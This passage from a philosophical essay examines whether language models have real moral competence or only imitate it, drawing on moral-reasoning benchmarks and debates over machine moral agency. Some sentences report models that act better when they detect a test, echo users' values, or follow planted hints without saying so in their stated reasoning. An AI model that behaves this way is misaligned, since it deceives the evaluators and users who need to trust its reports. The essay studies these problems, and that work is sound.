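The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone draws a stronger conclusion in IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*. He says that what we are seeing "is not moral reasoning", because the models only generate the most plausible continuation of a prompt. But knowing what engineers trained a system to do doesn't tell us what it had to learn in order to do it. Aristotle's learner, Clara, first shared her cake to please her father, and his approval was part of how she came to care about fairness. A model might likewise get better at predicting what a judge will write by learning which facts matter to a case. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, thinks models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding in this way. So a model's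 training makes its good answers weak evidence of moral reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't reason morally.

### Performance and competence

The philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities addressed this difficulty in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in February 2026. One of them is Joshua May, who argued that Batson's coin-flipping students had some real concern for morality. May explains in the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that the team distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

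OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* illustrates the distinction with a student who gets an exam question right by copying from his neighbour. Haas and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty for language models the facsimile problem. A model may be a rote imitator, giving answers in the form of moral arguments without using anything like moral reasoning to produce them.

Competence in this sense is less than what Kant or Aristotle wanted. It depends on which considerations lead to an answer, and a model could have it without caring about anything. Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Paul has at least some of that ability but lacks the disposition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models don't have competence if we reserve the word for agents capable of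 motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But researchers can study the weaker kind without deciding whether a machine could be a moral agent.

The weaker kind matters in practice. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide who receives an organ transplant, and the model's recommendations match the doctors' in a hundred past cases. The model should cope with a patient unlike any of the hundred if it has responded to how urgently each patient needs the organ and how likely each is to benefit. But if it has responded to phrases common in urgent patients' files, it may fail when a doctor writes in a different style. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Kant had much the same worry about the shopkeeper, whose good conduct was precarious because it came from the wrong source.

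May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He also says that researchers who credit models with moral expertise assume a capacity that nobody yet has tests for.

### A familiar case with the details changed

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, cases designed to make a model go wrong if it relies on familiar patterns. In their example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This sounds like incest, and the child would be the genetic half-sibling of the man who raises it. But the donor doesn't have sex with a relative and isn't genetically related to his son's wife, so several of the usual objections to incest don't apply. According to OKdiario, the case is unusual enough that it rarely appears in training data.

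A single answer to this question would reveal little, because thoughtful people might disagree about it. Comparing a model's answers to several versions is more informative. *Moral evaluations*, a set of slides by Moore and Gottlieb for a Stanford course, contrasts two. In one, the man's father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. The table adds two more versions and shows what we should expect from a model that reacts to the resemblance to incest and from one that responds to the relevant considerations.

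| Version | Model reacting to the resemblance | Model responding to the considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with the wife, hidden from the husband | Condemns it as incest | Objects to the deception and to the pressure on the wife |
| Clinic donation, with everyone's consent | Condemns it as incest | Drops those objections, but may worry about the child |
| The same donation, on a Tuesday | Condemns it as incest | Gives the same answer as before |
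| Clinic donation, but the husband believes the donor is a stranger | Condemns it as incest | Objects to the deception |

Both models condemn the first version, so a researcher who used only that one would learn almost nothing. The models respond differently to the clinic versions. Their reasons matter more than their verdicts, because someone who objects to all sperm donation on religious grounds would condemn every version and could still be perfectly competent. We would expect her to also object to deception, but only in the first and last versions.

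An altered case can provide much stronger evidence of competence than a stock question. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to be competent or a facsimile, and that a competent model answers a stock question acceptably 98 per cent of the time and a facsimile 95 per cent. One acceptable answer then raises the probability that the model is competent from 50 to about 51 per cent. Suppose also that a competent model handles all four versions of the donation case properly 80 per cent of the time, and a facsimile only 10 per cent. One success then raises the probability from 50 to about 89 per cent, which would take about 67 acceptable answers to stock questions.

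But the 10 per cent figure would not last. The donation case has appeared in Nature and in newspapers, so later models may train on it along with commentary explaining the right distinctions. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of new cases, or a way to generate them. Varying ten details of a story, with two settings for each, would give them 1,024 versions, and probably no one has written out an answer to every one. A model that handled them all could still be using some shortcut, but it couldn't just be looking up stored answers, as Block's machine does.

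### Which details ought to matter

The table assumes that consent matters and the day of the week does not. Haas and colleagues use the term moral multidimensionality for the way many considerations, relevant and irrelevant, can bear on one decision. Even choosing a dish in a restaurant can involve animal welfare, health, cost and family custom. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party, and nobody thinks the day of the week makes a difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to change one detail at a time and check that a model's judgement changes when, and only when, it should. Passing such a test would be positive evidence of the model's competence, as well as a failed attempt to expose its flaws.

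Models often fail the second half of this check. Haas and colleagues describe a case in which models gave very different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to reply briefly in their own words or choose from a list. Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

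The remaining challenge Haas and colleagues raise is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a test designed in one place may give a low score to a reasonable answer from another. May and his co-authors think dealing with this might eventually require a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. A related difficulty, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, is that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own.

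Adapting to an audience can show sensitivity or, as with the village worthy, a lack of principles. There is some evidence that models adapt to their users. IBM describes a study in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed more than 300,000 conversations and found that Claude often repeated the values its users had expressed. It strongly resisted a request in only about 3 per cent of conversations. But most people who ask for advice about personal growth are not asking for anything objectionable, so the low rate is not in itself a failing.

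*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on real moral dilemmas. The models agreed with people when people largely agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of their views and relied on a narrower set of values. We would expect this from a system that had learned the majority's opinion, but a competent person with firm views would not reflect everyone else's opinions either.

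### When nobody points out what matters

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "May Marta use her confused father's savings to pay for her car without telling him?" Every detail in the question matters. In life, Marta might spend her Saturday sorting her father's post, throwing out newspapers, having him sign three forms, one of which transfers his savings, arguing with him about the kettle and making soup. A friend who heard about the day would have to notice that form before she could say anything useful, but whoever wrote the question has already picked out the relevant facts for the model.

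In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call the ability to notice such things moral sensitivity. They surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that evaluate language models' ethical abilities. All but one tested whether models could reach moral verdicts, but only 33 asked for justifications. Although 23 looked at moral sensitivity in some way, Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one had models extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information. Three tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with some reference standard, but only 10 considered whether a verdict that differed from the standard was still reasonable.

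Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how models perform when nobody has picked out the morally relevant features of a case for them. Their first experiment used twelve short cases from published research. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list the morally relevant features of each case, divide 100 points between them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Twenty-two members of the public did the same for three cases each. Another 590 people then compared pairs of responses and judged which was better at each of the five tasks.

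Four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the humans did, and none was significantly worse at anything. The advantage was modest, though. Under Kilov and colleagues' statistical model, a judge would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers for comparison. This time no model was significantly better than the members of the public at identifying the relevant features, and three were significantly worse. A judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the human one about 41 per cent of the time, down from about 53 per cent in the first experiment. Claude and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at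 weighing the features. But the models did about as well as the humans at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, so their main weakness seems to be working out what matters.

The facsimile problem would lead us to expect this result, but there are other explanations. Unlike the old cases, the new ones had irrelevant details and were unpublished. The models may have done better in the first experiment because they had seen those cases before, not because someone had highlighted the relevant features. The human answers were also better than typical ones, because Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several for each case but used the first answer from each model. They did this in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the change between them, but it means that three models gave worse answers than a good one from the public, not necessarily worse than an average one.

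The philosophers did no better than the public at any of the tasks, which surprised Kilov and colleagues. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps untrained judges can't recognise when it does. If they can't, their preferences are also an imperfect measure of moral skill in models, including in the studies that compared GPT-4 with students and with Appiah.

### Newer models and a more hopeful reading

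The models in that study are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is more favourable. Most of it comes from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of moral dilemmas for testing how models reason. For each dilemma, a philosopher wrote a rubric listing what a good analysis should include, such as identifying everyone the decision affects. Another program then checks the model's response against each item. Strong models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the rubric items.

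Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers wrote marking schemes while the models wrote essays. A writer may be aware of a consideration and still leave it out of an essay. So they asked models to write marking schemes too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. These models' essays on the same dilemmas had scored 68 and 71 per cent.

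Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers' schemes. The benchmark's instructions said each item should describe something most good responses would include, but by that standard 44 per cent of the items were too specific, for example because they required a response to make two points at once. After Zhu and Lazar had two models rewrite those items, the average essay score rose from 71 to 89 per cent.

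Some of this rise was inevitable because more general requirements are easier to meet. The rewriting is justified if the original items were too narrow, but other language models decided which ones were. The comparison of marking schemes has a similar weakness. It measures how much of the philosopher's list appears in the model's, so a model isn't penalised for adding extra items. Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning is not a matter of listing as many considerations as possible.

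The most puzzling result is that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote marking schemes that covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' items, slightly more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its essays scored only 54 per cent, compared with Gemini's 72. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. A sceptic could reply that learning to predict text makes it easy to list the considerations people usually raise, so this task is the worst test for telling competence from a facsimile. Both could be right, because knowing what people consider relevant is a real ability but only part of moral competence.

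Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent marking schemes and still fail in messier settings, where it has to work out for itself what matters. They also say their results don't settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons. MoReBench's carefully prepared dilemmas can't show whether newer models have overcome the weakness that Kilov and colleagues found. Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes that the best systems are now probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

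*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that could help to answer the question. The method generates short stories covering different moral concerns and social settings, then changes details that shouldn't matter morally. If a model picks out the father's confusion as relevant when Marta drives a blue car, it should also do so when she drives a red one. Nobody has to decide which list of features is correct, which avoids the problem of using one model to mark another. But consistency is not enough for competence, since a model that named only "possible harm" in every story would be perfectly consistent.

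### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Most of these tests rely on the reasons that models give. Arnold and Scheutz wanted machines whose recorded reasons are the ones that produce their actions. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates everything else, so the explanation is not that kind of record. It may describe what led to the answer, or it may only be the sort of explanation that usually accompanies such an answer.

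The opposite answers that Haas and colleagues mention show how an explanation can go wrong. Suppose a model is asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake. It answers yes when it replies in its own words, because patients' safety comes first, but no when it has to choose from a list, because loyalty matters. Both reasons are respectable, and both may have played some role. But neither explanation mentions the format of the question, which made the difference, since nothing else changed.

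Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems more promising. The answer can depend on that reasoning, but it doesn't have to depend on all of it, and other things can affect the answer too. Outside ethics, researchers have planted hints in questions and found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its conclusions. They can edit the written reasoning, for instance by deleting the step about patients' safety, and see whether the model still reaches the same conclusion. If it does, that step probably wasn't needed. They can also use the points that models assigned in Kilov and colleagues' experiments. If a model gives 60 of its 100 points to a promise and 5 to an inconvenience, removing the promise from the story should affect its verdict much more than removing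 the inconvenience. If the model is equally sure of its verdict in both cases, it has misreported what it was responding to. Passing this check would show that the explanation predicts what the model does, which plausibility alone cannot show, but it would not prove that the explanation is complete.

Language models sometimes detect that researchers are testing them, and may then behave better than they would with ordinary users. This makes good answers in a test weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

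### People rationalise too

It may seem unfair to demand all this of a machine when people can fall short of it too. Batson's students ignored the coin and sincerely believed that they had been fair. People's judgements also change with the wording of a question. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most people chose the programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same certain outcome as 400 deaths, most people chose the gamble. In Moore and Gottlieb's slides, a student asks whether we could prove that humans are morally competent by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models.

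The objection is correct that a few failures can't show that a model has no competence, since by that standard people would have none either. Competence comes in degrees, and it depends on how often an agent goes wrong and on which questions. There is some evidence that models and people differ in this respect. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions. Kilov and colleagues compared models with people on the same cases, and the people did better on some of the tasks.

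There is also a reason to interpret the same test result differently for a person and a model. Someone who explains well why it was wrong to cheat the widow has not read millions of similar explanations, so she most likely answers well because she understands the matter. For a model, imitation of a vast number of such explanations is a serious alternative. We also see what people do over many years and what they are willing to give up, so we don't have to judge them by their answers alone.

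A person who sees both descriptions of the disease programmes side by side will often admit that her choices conflict and try to reconcile them. This is some evidence that she was trying to respond to what matters and made a mistake. A model's answer will usually acknowledge the conflict too, but this is weaker evidence if models tend to agree with whatever the user has just said. A better test would be whether the correction carries over to a new case when nobody mentions the old one.

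None of this requires a competent model to make the same mistakes as people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes judging models by structural conditions instead of by a human baseline. But to find out whether we hold machines to a stricter standard than ourselves, we need to give people and models the same altered cases, as Zhu and Lazar also recommend for tests of moral analysis. We could then see, for instance, how many people condemn the clinic donation as incest. If half did, a model that made the same mistake would be no worse than many of us, but a hospital would still have good reason not to let it decide who receives a transplant.

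## Whether flawless conduct could be enough

Language models' moral answers are hard to interpret partly because the models sometimes fail, as when an irrelevant detail changes a verdict. Suppose instead that a machine working nights in a care home always acts and speaks as a good person would, whether or not anybody is watching. When a resident called Rosa wakes up frightened, it sits with her until she falls asleep. When she asks whether she is dying, it tells her the truth gently. It finds a ring she lost years ago and has forgotten, and gives it back. The machine feels nothing, so it isn't fond of Rosa and takes no satisfaction in comforting her.

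Glaucon's ring would not expose this machine, and neither would an altered test case, because we have assumed that it behaves well everywhere. We can still ask whether it lacks something that a good person has. Philosophers who discuss such machines often run together three claims:

1. Conduct is evidence of morality. Good behaviour gives us a reason to think an agent is moral, but we could be wrong.
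2. Conduct is what morality consists in. An agent that behaves well in every situation is moral, whatever goes on inside it.
3. Conduct is all we need for practical trust. We can rely on an agent that behaves well, whether or not it is moral.

People can accept some of these and reject others. The manager of the care home might put the machine in charge of the night shift and still think it no more moral than a smoke alarm. The imaginary case mainly tests whether morality consists in conduct. We don't need evidence about the machine, since we already know how it behaves and that it feels nothing.

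### A table, an adviser and a set of weights

The machine could work from a list in which programmers have written down the right response to every situation that could arise in the home. It would look up the matching entry, much as Block's machine looks up its replies. If Rosa were allergic to the usual sedative, a different entry would prescribe a different drug, so the machine's behaviour varies with every fact that matters. But if a programmer had mistyped the entry about the allergy, the machine would have given Rosa the wrong drug and gone on treating everybody else perfectly, because no general concern for patients' health connects the entries. Any credit belongs to the programmers, as it does with Block's machine.

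Nobody could build this machine either. If 300 yes-or-no details could matter, the table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that behaved well across so many situations would have to do something other than look them up. The table is therefore a weak objection to treating conduct as evidence of morality, but a better one to the claim that morality consists in conduct. Proudfoot points out that unless we read Turing's test as making success logically sufficient for intelligence, we can deny that Block's machine is intelligent. Similarly, people who treat good conduct only as evidence can deny that the table makes a machine moral.

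In a second design, the machine sends everything it sees and hears to a wise nurse in another building and does whatever she tells it. An onlooker who concluded that somebody kind and sensible was looking after Rosa would be mistaken only about where that person was. But the machine consults the nurse because its designers built it to, whereas a trainee might ask for advice because she cares about her patients.

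In a third design, the machine works out what to do. It represents Rosa's fear, her wish to know the truth and the needs of the resident next door, gives each some weight and acts on the result. It could treat an unfamiliar kind of patient well without a stored entry or an instruction. This machine has what Haas and colleagues call moral competence, so it can respond to the relevant facts even if it lacks something else.

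The philosopher Deborah Johnson would say that none of these machines is a moral agent. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), a review of this debate, quotes her argument that computer systems will always be the products of human decisions, however independently they behave. It also gives the usual reply that parents supply a child's genes and much of her upbringing. If being shaped by others ruled out moral agency, people wouldn't be moral agents either.

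This reply is convincing for the machine that weighs reasons, but not for the machine with the table. The table's programmers decided in advance what the machine would do about Rosa, whereas parents don't decide in advance what their daughter will do about each person she meets. So how conduct comes about seems to make a moral difference, even when the conduct is the same.

### Moral agency without a mind

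The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders come close to saying that moral agency consists in conduct. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they defend a "mind-less morality" and argue that what counts as a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail we include when we describe something. If we describe a nurse in full detail, moral agency seems to require a human mind. If we describe her more abstractly, we say only that she interacts with her surroundings, can change without an immediate outside cause, and can adjust how she changes in light of what happens. On their view, a machine that meets these three conditions can also be a moral agent, with or without mental states.

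The table is a difficult case for this account. An inspector who could read the program would see a fixed list. If the entries took account of everything that had happened in the home so far, a visitor who saw only the machine's behaviour would think it learned from experience. The machine would seem to meet the last condition at the visitor's level of abstraction but not at the inspector's. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since they treat agency as relative to a level of abstraction. But many people think that whether something is a moral agent shouldn't depend on how much of it we look at.

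One of their arguments is that nobody has privileged access to an agent's mental states. We attribute them to other people from what we can observe, so a definition that requires them asks for something we can't check. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this is no reason to change the definition. They cite Linda Johansson, who accepted in 2010 that moral agency may require mental states, but proposed treating anything that shows the usual outward signs as if it had them. Her proposal keeps the ordinary concept and uses conduct as evidence for applying it.

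Floridi and Sanders also have a practical reason for their definition. Teams write modern software, often using parts whose origins they don't know, and the program may behave in ways that none of them could foresee. When it causes harm, there may be no individual to hold responsible. Floridi and Sanders would call the program itself the source of the evil. They would not blame it, because it has no psychology, but they would allow people to censure or modify it.

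One objection is that the definition is too broad. A thermostat that learns when a family gets home, and so keeps their baby warm, seems to meet the three conditions and does some good, but few people would call it a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders could answer that they are only identifying the sources of good and evil. But then calling Rosa's machine a moral agent does not settle whether it deserves praise, and they may not disagree much with a Kantian who thinks its conduct has no moral worth.

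Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson made a similar claim about acts in 2007. They wrote that a machine can do the morally correct thing without free will or intentions, as long as its action conforms to what is right and it can cite an acceptable principle. The machine would need more than this to be responsible for the act. Rosa's machine meets their standard, but so does Kant's shopkeeper, who charges the right price and can explain why it is fair.

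### Bohn and Proudfoot on the moral Turing test

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn asks more directly whether a machine can act morally. In 2024 Bohn defended the moral Turing test as a "good sufficiency test" of whether it can. As with Turing's game, a machine that fails might still be able to do so. Aleksei Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, takes "acting morally" here to mean being a moral agent, with enough autonomy to choose the act.

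Bohn doesn't seem to rely on machines being conscious. *It's easier said than done to teach ethics and morality*, a sponsored article from his university, the University of Agder, quotes him comparing artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming Hamlet. If an unconscious machine could pass his test, he would apparently have to say it acted morally even though nothing mattered to it.

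Calling the MTT a "sufficiency test" could mean that passing it is strong evidence that a machine acts morally, or that conversing well enough to pass is all there is to acting morally. Litmus paper is a test in the first sense. Its turning red is enough to show that a liquid is acidic, but being acidic doesn't consist in turning paper red. Antipov interprets the MTT in the second sense and calls it behaviourist. Bohn's phrase fits both interpretations, but the claim about evidence is much easier to defend.

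Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). According to Antipov, she objects that the moral test can give false positives, because a machine could pass thanks to a cunning programmer or a gullible judge. She has raised the same problem for behaviourist readings of Turing's own game, since fooling an interrogator doesn't show that the machine behaved as a person would.

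How much false positives matter depends on how many machines really act morally. Suppose that 5 machines in 100 do, that 90 per cent of those pass, and that 10 per cent of the others pass by trickery. On average, 4.5 machines that act morally and 9.5 that do not will pass, so only about a third of those that pass will act morally. If better judges cut the false positive rate to 1 per cent, that share will rise to about 83 per cent. Proudfoot's objection is therefore a serious one to the claim that passing is good evidence, but a better test could reduce the problem.

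Part of this objection doesn't apply to Rosa's machine, because we have assumed that it behaves well and doesn't just persuade a judge that it does. The concern about a cunning programmer still applies, since extremely cunning programmers wrote the table.

Proudfoot thinks Turing treated intelligence as something that depends on how people respond to it. It would also be difficult to defend the MTT by treating morality the same way. The village worthy seemed good to everyone around him, so if being good meant seeming good to average judges, Confucius would have been wrong to condemn him.

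*In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2025) is a three-page reply to Proudfoot. Antipov cites it for the point that the test detects artificial morality, not natural morality. He explains artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable rules. This distinction makes the test easier to defend, because critics can no longer object that the machine lacks a human conscience. But the conclusion is less interesting if artificial morality doesn't include whatever makes a person's conduct moral. Gullible judges also remain a worry, since they could be as wrong about artificial morality as about natural morality.

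### Grasping what a situation means

Bernd Carsten Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), argues that computers lack an understanding of meaning, which is more basic than feeling. He imagines that he pushes an old lady off the pavement and into the road. We can't judge this until we know whether he was saving her from a reckless skater, doing what she had asked or trying to kill her. It may also matter whether a passing bird startled him or he had taken drugs. Any situation contains endless facts, and no procedure can determine in advance which are relevant. Stahl thinks people can pick out the relevant ones because they understand what the situation means.

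Stahl follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that a word's meaning lies in its use. To understand moral language, a computer would therefore have to take part in the life in which people use it. Children grow into that life through upbringing and learning, and Stahl suggests that a computer might need a body and emotions to do the same. He predicted that computers would fail the MTT because they process data without grasping its meaning.

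Stahl limited this conclusion to the computers of his day, and admitted that it would be hard to show that no computer could ever understand meaning. He also conceded that if a computer passed Turing's original test, there would be no good reason to think it couldn't pass the moral one. According to *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging the moral behaviour of language models, researchers have since found that GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test. Stahl's prediction now looks less safe, although passing wouldn't show that the model understood anything. He himself thought a pass would call for further debate about what it meant.

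Rosa's machine always responds to the relevant facts. If Stahl is right that this takes understanding, then either the machine understands or someone else understood for it. The programmers did so for the table, and the nurse did so for the adviser. Nobody does so for the machine that weighs reasons, so on Stahl's account it would have to grasp what Rosa's situation means. He left open whether it would also need emotions to reason in a sufficiently human way.

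### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, that even perfect decisions would not be enough. They describe a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He joins the army when his country justly defends itself against an invasion by such people, and he obeys all the rules of war. It still seems wrong to send him into battle, because hatred is his reason for every killing. They argue that a robot couldn't act for the right reasons either, even if its decisions were as good as a person's or better. Their explanation, which Behdadi and Munthe quote, is that an artificial intelligence could never have consciousness, practical wisdom or the intuitions that moral reflection requires.

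The racist soldier acts for a terrible reason, whereas Rosa's machine has no hatred or greed. The example shows that bad reasons can spoil good conduct, but it doesn't follow that good conduct without any reasons is just as objectionable. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also have to show that the machine has no reasons. Behdadi and Munthe think the argument begs the question by assuming that a machine couldn't have practical wisdom, which may consist in dispositions that a machine could share. The machine that weighs reasons sits with Rosa because she is frightened, and her fear is what makes sitting with her right.

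"Because" may not mean the same thing here as it does for a person. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, but the cold isn't its reason for doing so. A nurse who sits with Rosa because Rosa is frightened treats that fear as a reason to stay. The weighing machine does more than a thermostat, since it compares the fear with other considerations and can explain the result, but critics think it still lacks what would make the fear matter to it.

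### Whether values require feelings

Carissa Véliz defends this criticism in *Moral zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without any experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms function like zombies, and that neither can be moral agents. She argues that a responsible agent has to understand what it is to hurt someone, and that nobody can understand this without having felt pain. She also argues that beings that don't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. She says an algorithm's "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and the third design does work this way.

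The argument about pain seems too strong. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and presumably they can still learn why hurting others is wrong. Véliz could answer that these people know other kinds of suffering, such as grief or fear, and can understand pain by comparison, whereas Rosa's machine has nothing to compare it with.

Kant's example of a grieving man challenges the argument about valuing. The man is no longer moved by other people's troubles but helps them anyway, so he seems to value their welfare while feeling nothing for them. But he can still feel grief, so he isn't a being without feelings. Examples from human life can show that an agent doesn't need a particular feeling at a particular moment, but not that an agent could do without feelings altogether, since everyone we know has some.

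Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the requirement more directly. She argues that several capacities moral agency needs, including acting, having moral concepts and responding to moral reasons, don't require consciousness. If she is right, the weighing machine could be a moral agent without being conscious. On Aristotle's view, it would still fall short of full virtue because it would take no pleasure in acting well, whereas his temperate man enjoys his self-restraint.

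Much of our unease about the machine may also come from what Rosa loses. If her son told her that the machine had never cared about her, she might be hurt, as she would be if she learned that an old friend had visited only out of duty. People want to matter to those who look after them, and she doesn't matter to the machine. But we don't think worse of a surgeon who operates perfectly while feeling nothing for the patient. Rosa could be missing something valuable in a relationship even if the machine does everything morality requires of it.

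### Crediting other people on their conduct

The best-known reply to all these critics, adapted from Turing's reply to Jefferson, is that we can't see into our neighbours' minds either. If their conduct is enough for us to call them moral, a machine that behaves as well or better should count as moral too.

But we judge neighbours on more than their conduct. We also know that they have bodies and brains like ours and grew up in much the same way. Each of us knows from our own case that a creature of this kind can care about others, so a neighbour's kindness is good evidence that she does. The same conduct is weaker evidence when it comes from something we know is built differently. It can still count as evidence, though, and a critic who would reject any machine, however it was built and whatever it did, would need to explain why.

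The reply also can't show that Rosa's machine is moral. When we judge a neighbour moral by her conduct, we think it reveals her concern, and we withdraw the judgment if we discover she had none. We already know the machine feels nothing. If feeling is necessary for morality, no amount of good conduct can make up for its absence. The claim that feeling isn't necessary needs an argument, and the way we judge neighbours doesn't supply one.

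John Danaher defends a similar reply in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), but to the question of when we owe a robot moral concern, as we do a child or a dog. His "ethical behaviourism" holds that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves in roughly the same ways as other beings that have it. He accepts that a capacity such as feeling pain may be what gives a being moral status, but thinks that behaviour is sufficient evidence of the capacity, because we have no better evidence about one another.

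His point about evidence also applies to moral agents. If behaviour can justify believing that a robot suffers, it can presumably justify believing that a robot acts from concern. But his conclusion about moral status doesn't apply to them, because a being can be owed moral concern without being a moral agent. We owe a newborn baby concern, for example, although she can't do right or wrong. And if only beings that feel are owed concern, we owe Rosa's machine none, even if it is a moral agent. His principle about evidence doesn't help with this machine either, since we have assumed that it has no feelings.

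### Relying on the machine

The manager of the care home may not mind how this debate turns out. *Black Box Deployed* argues that developers don't need to establish that a language model has genuine moral understanding before they can responsibly use it, because this requirement might exclude systems that come close to acting well in a wide range of circumstances. Antipov also separates trust from morality, concluding that the MTT can help show that a system is ethically safe but cannot prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense.

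We could rely on a machine if we knew it would behave well in every situation, but a manager sees it in only some. Suppose it has worked 1,000 nights without a fault. Even if future nights are like past ones, this record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 nights in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, 500 homes using the machine every night would have about 550 bad nights a year between them. We also can't predict much from the record about how the machine would behave in a fire or an epidemic if neither has happened yet. For that, it would help to know whether the machine was using a table, an adviser or a set of weights. Conduct may be all that matters for trust in the end, but we need to look at more than past conduct to predict future conduct.

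Trusting a machine can also do harm even if the machine never makes a mistake. Antipov compares moral judgement to finding one's way around a city, a skill people lose when they rely on satellite navigation. Carers who leave every difficult decision to a flawless machine might stop noticing when a resident is frightened. He recommends, especially in medicine, that a human make the crucial decision and take full responsibility for it.

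If the machine ever did fail and gave Rosa the wrong drug, her family would want someone to answer for it. Floridi and Sanders would call the machine the source of the harm but not blame it, and its makers might say they couldn't have predicted what it would do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some suggest that a person should agree in advance to take responsibility for what the machine does. Behdadi and Munthe object that if the machine really were a moral agent that deserved blame, a volunteer couldn't remove its blame by accepting it on the machine's behalf.

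### Asking how to treat it

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking what makes something a moral agent. People in the debate use so many different concepts of moral agency that they often aren't really disagreeing, and their definitions give little guidance about what to do. Behdadi and Munthe would instead ask how far machines should be included in practices whose participants we normally treat as moral agents. They don't claim that good conduct is enough for inclusion, and leave that question to ethical argument about the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do and how including it would affect people.

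In the care home, this lets the manager answer several smaller questions separately, without first deciding whether the machine is a moral agent. She can let it hold the keys to the medicine cabinet if it is reliable, and consider its opinion about a resident's treatment if it gives good reasons. Thanking it might be a harmless habit, or might encourage lonely residents to believe that it loves them.

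However, some of the smaller questions can't be answered without returning to the old one. Part of the point of blaming someone is that she may feel remorse and try to make amends. The machine would apologise and change its behaviour but wouldn't feel sorry. To decide whether blaming it made sense, the manager would have to know whether blame requires an agent that can feel sorry, which is one of the questions Behdadi and Munthe hoped to set aside. They accept that the old arguments can still be useful, as long as people use them to decide how to act.

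They also suggest that if we are unsure, we should treat machines as moral agents, because wrongly excluding a real one would be worse than wrongly including a machine that isn't one. But wrongly including a machine can also do harm. Stahl notes the worry that people might use a machine's supposed responsibility to avoid their own. If the home's owners had bought a cheap machine that they knew to be faulty, calling it a moral agent could help them escape blame for Rosa's death. Being cautious could therefore mean including the machine in some practices and excluding it from others.

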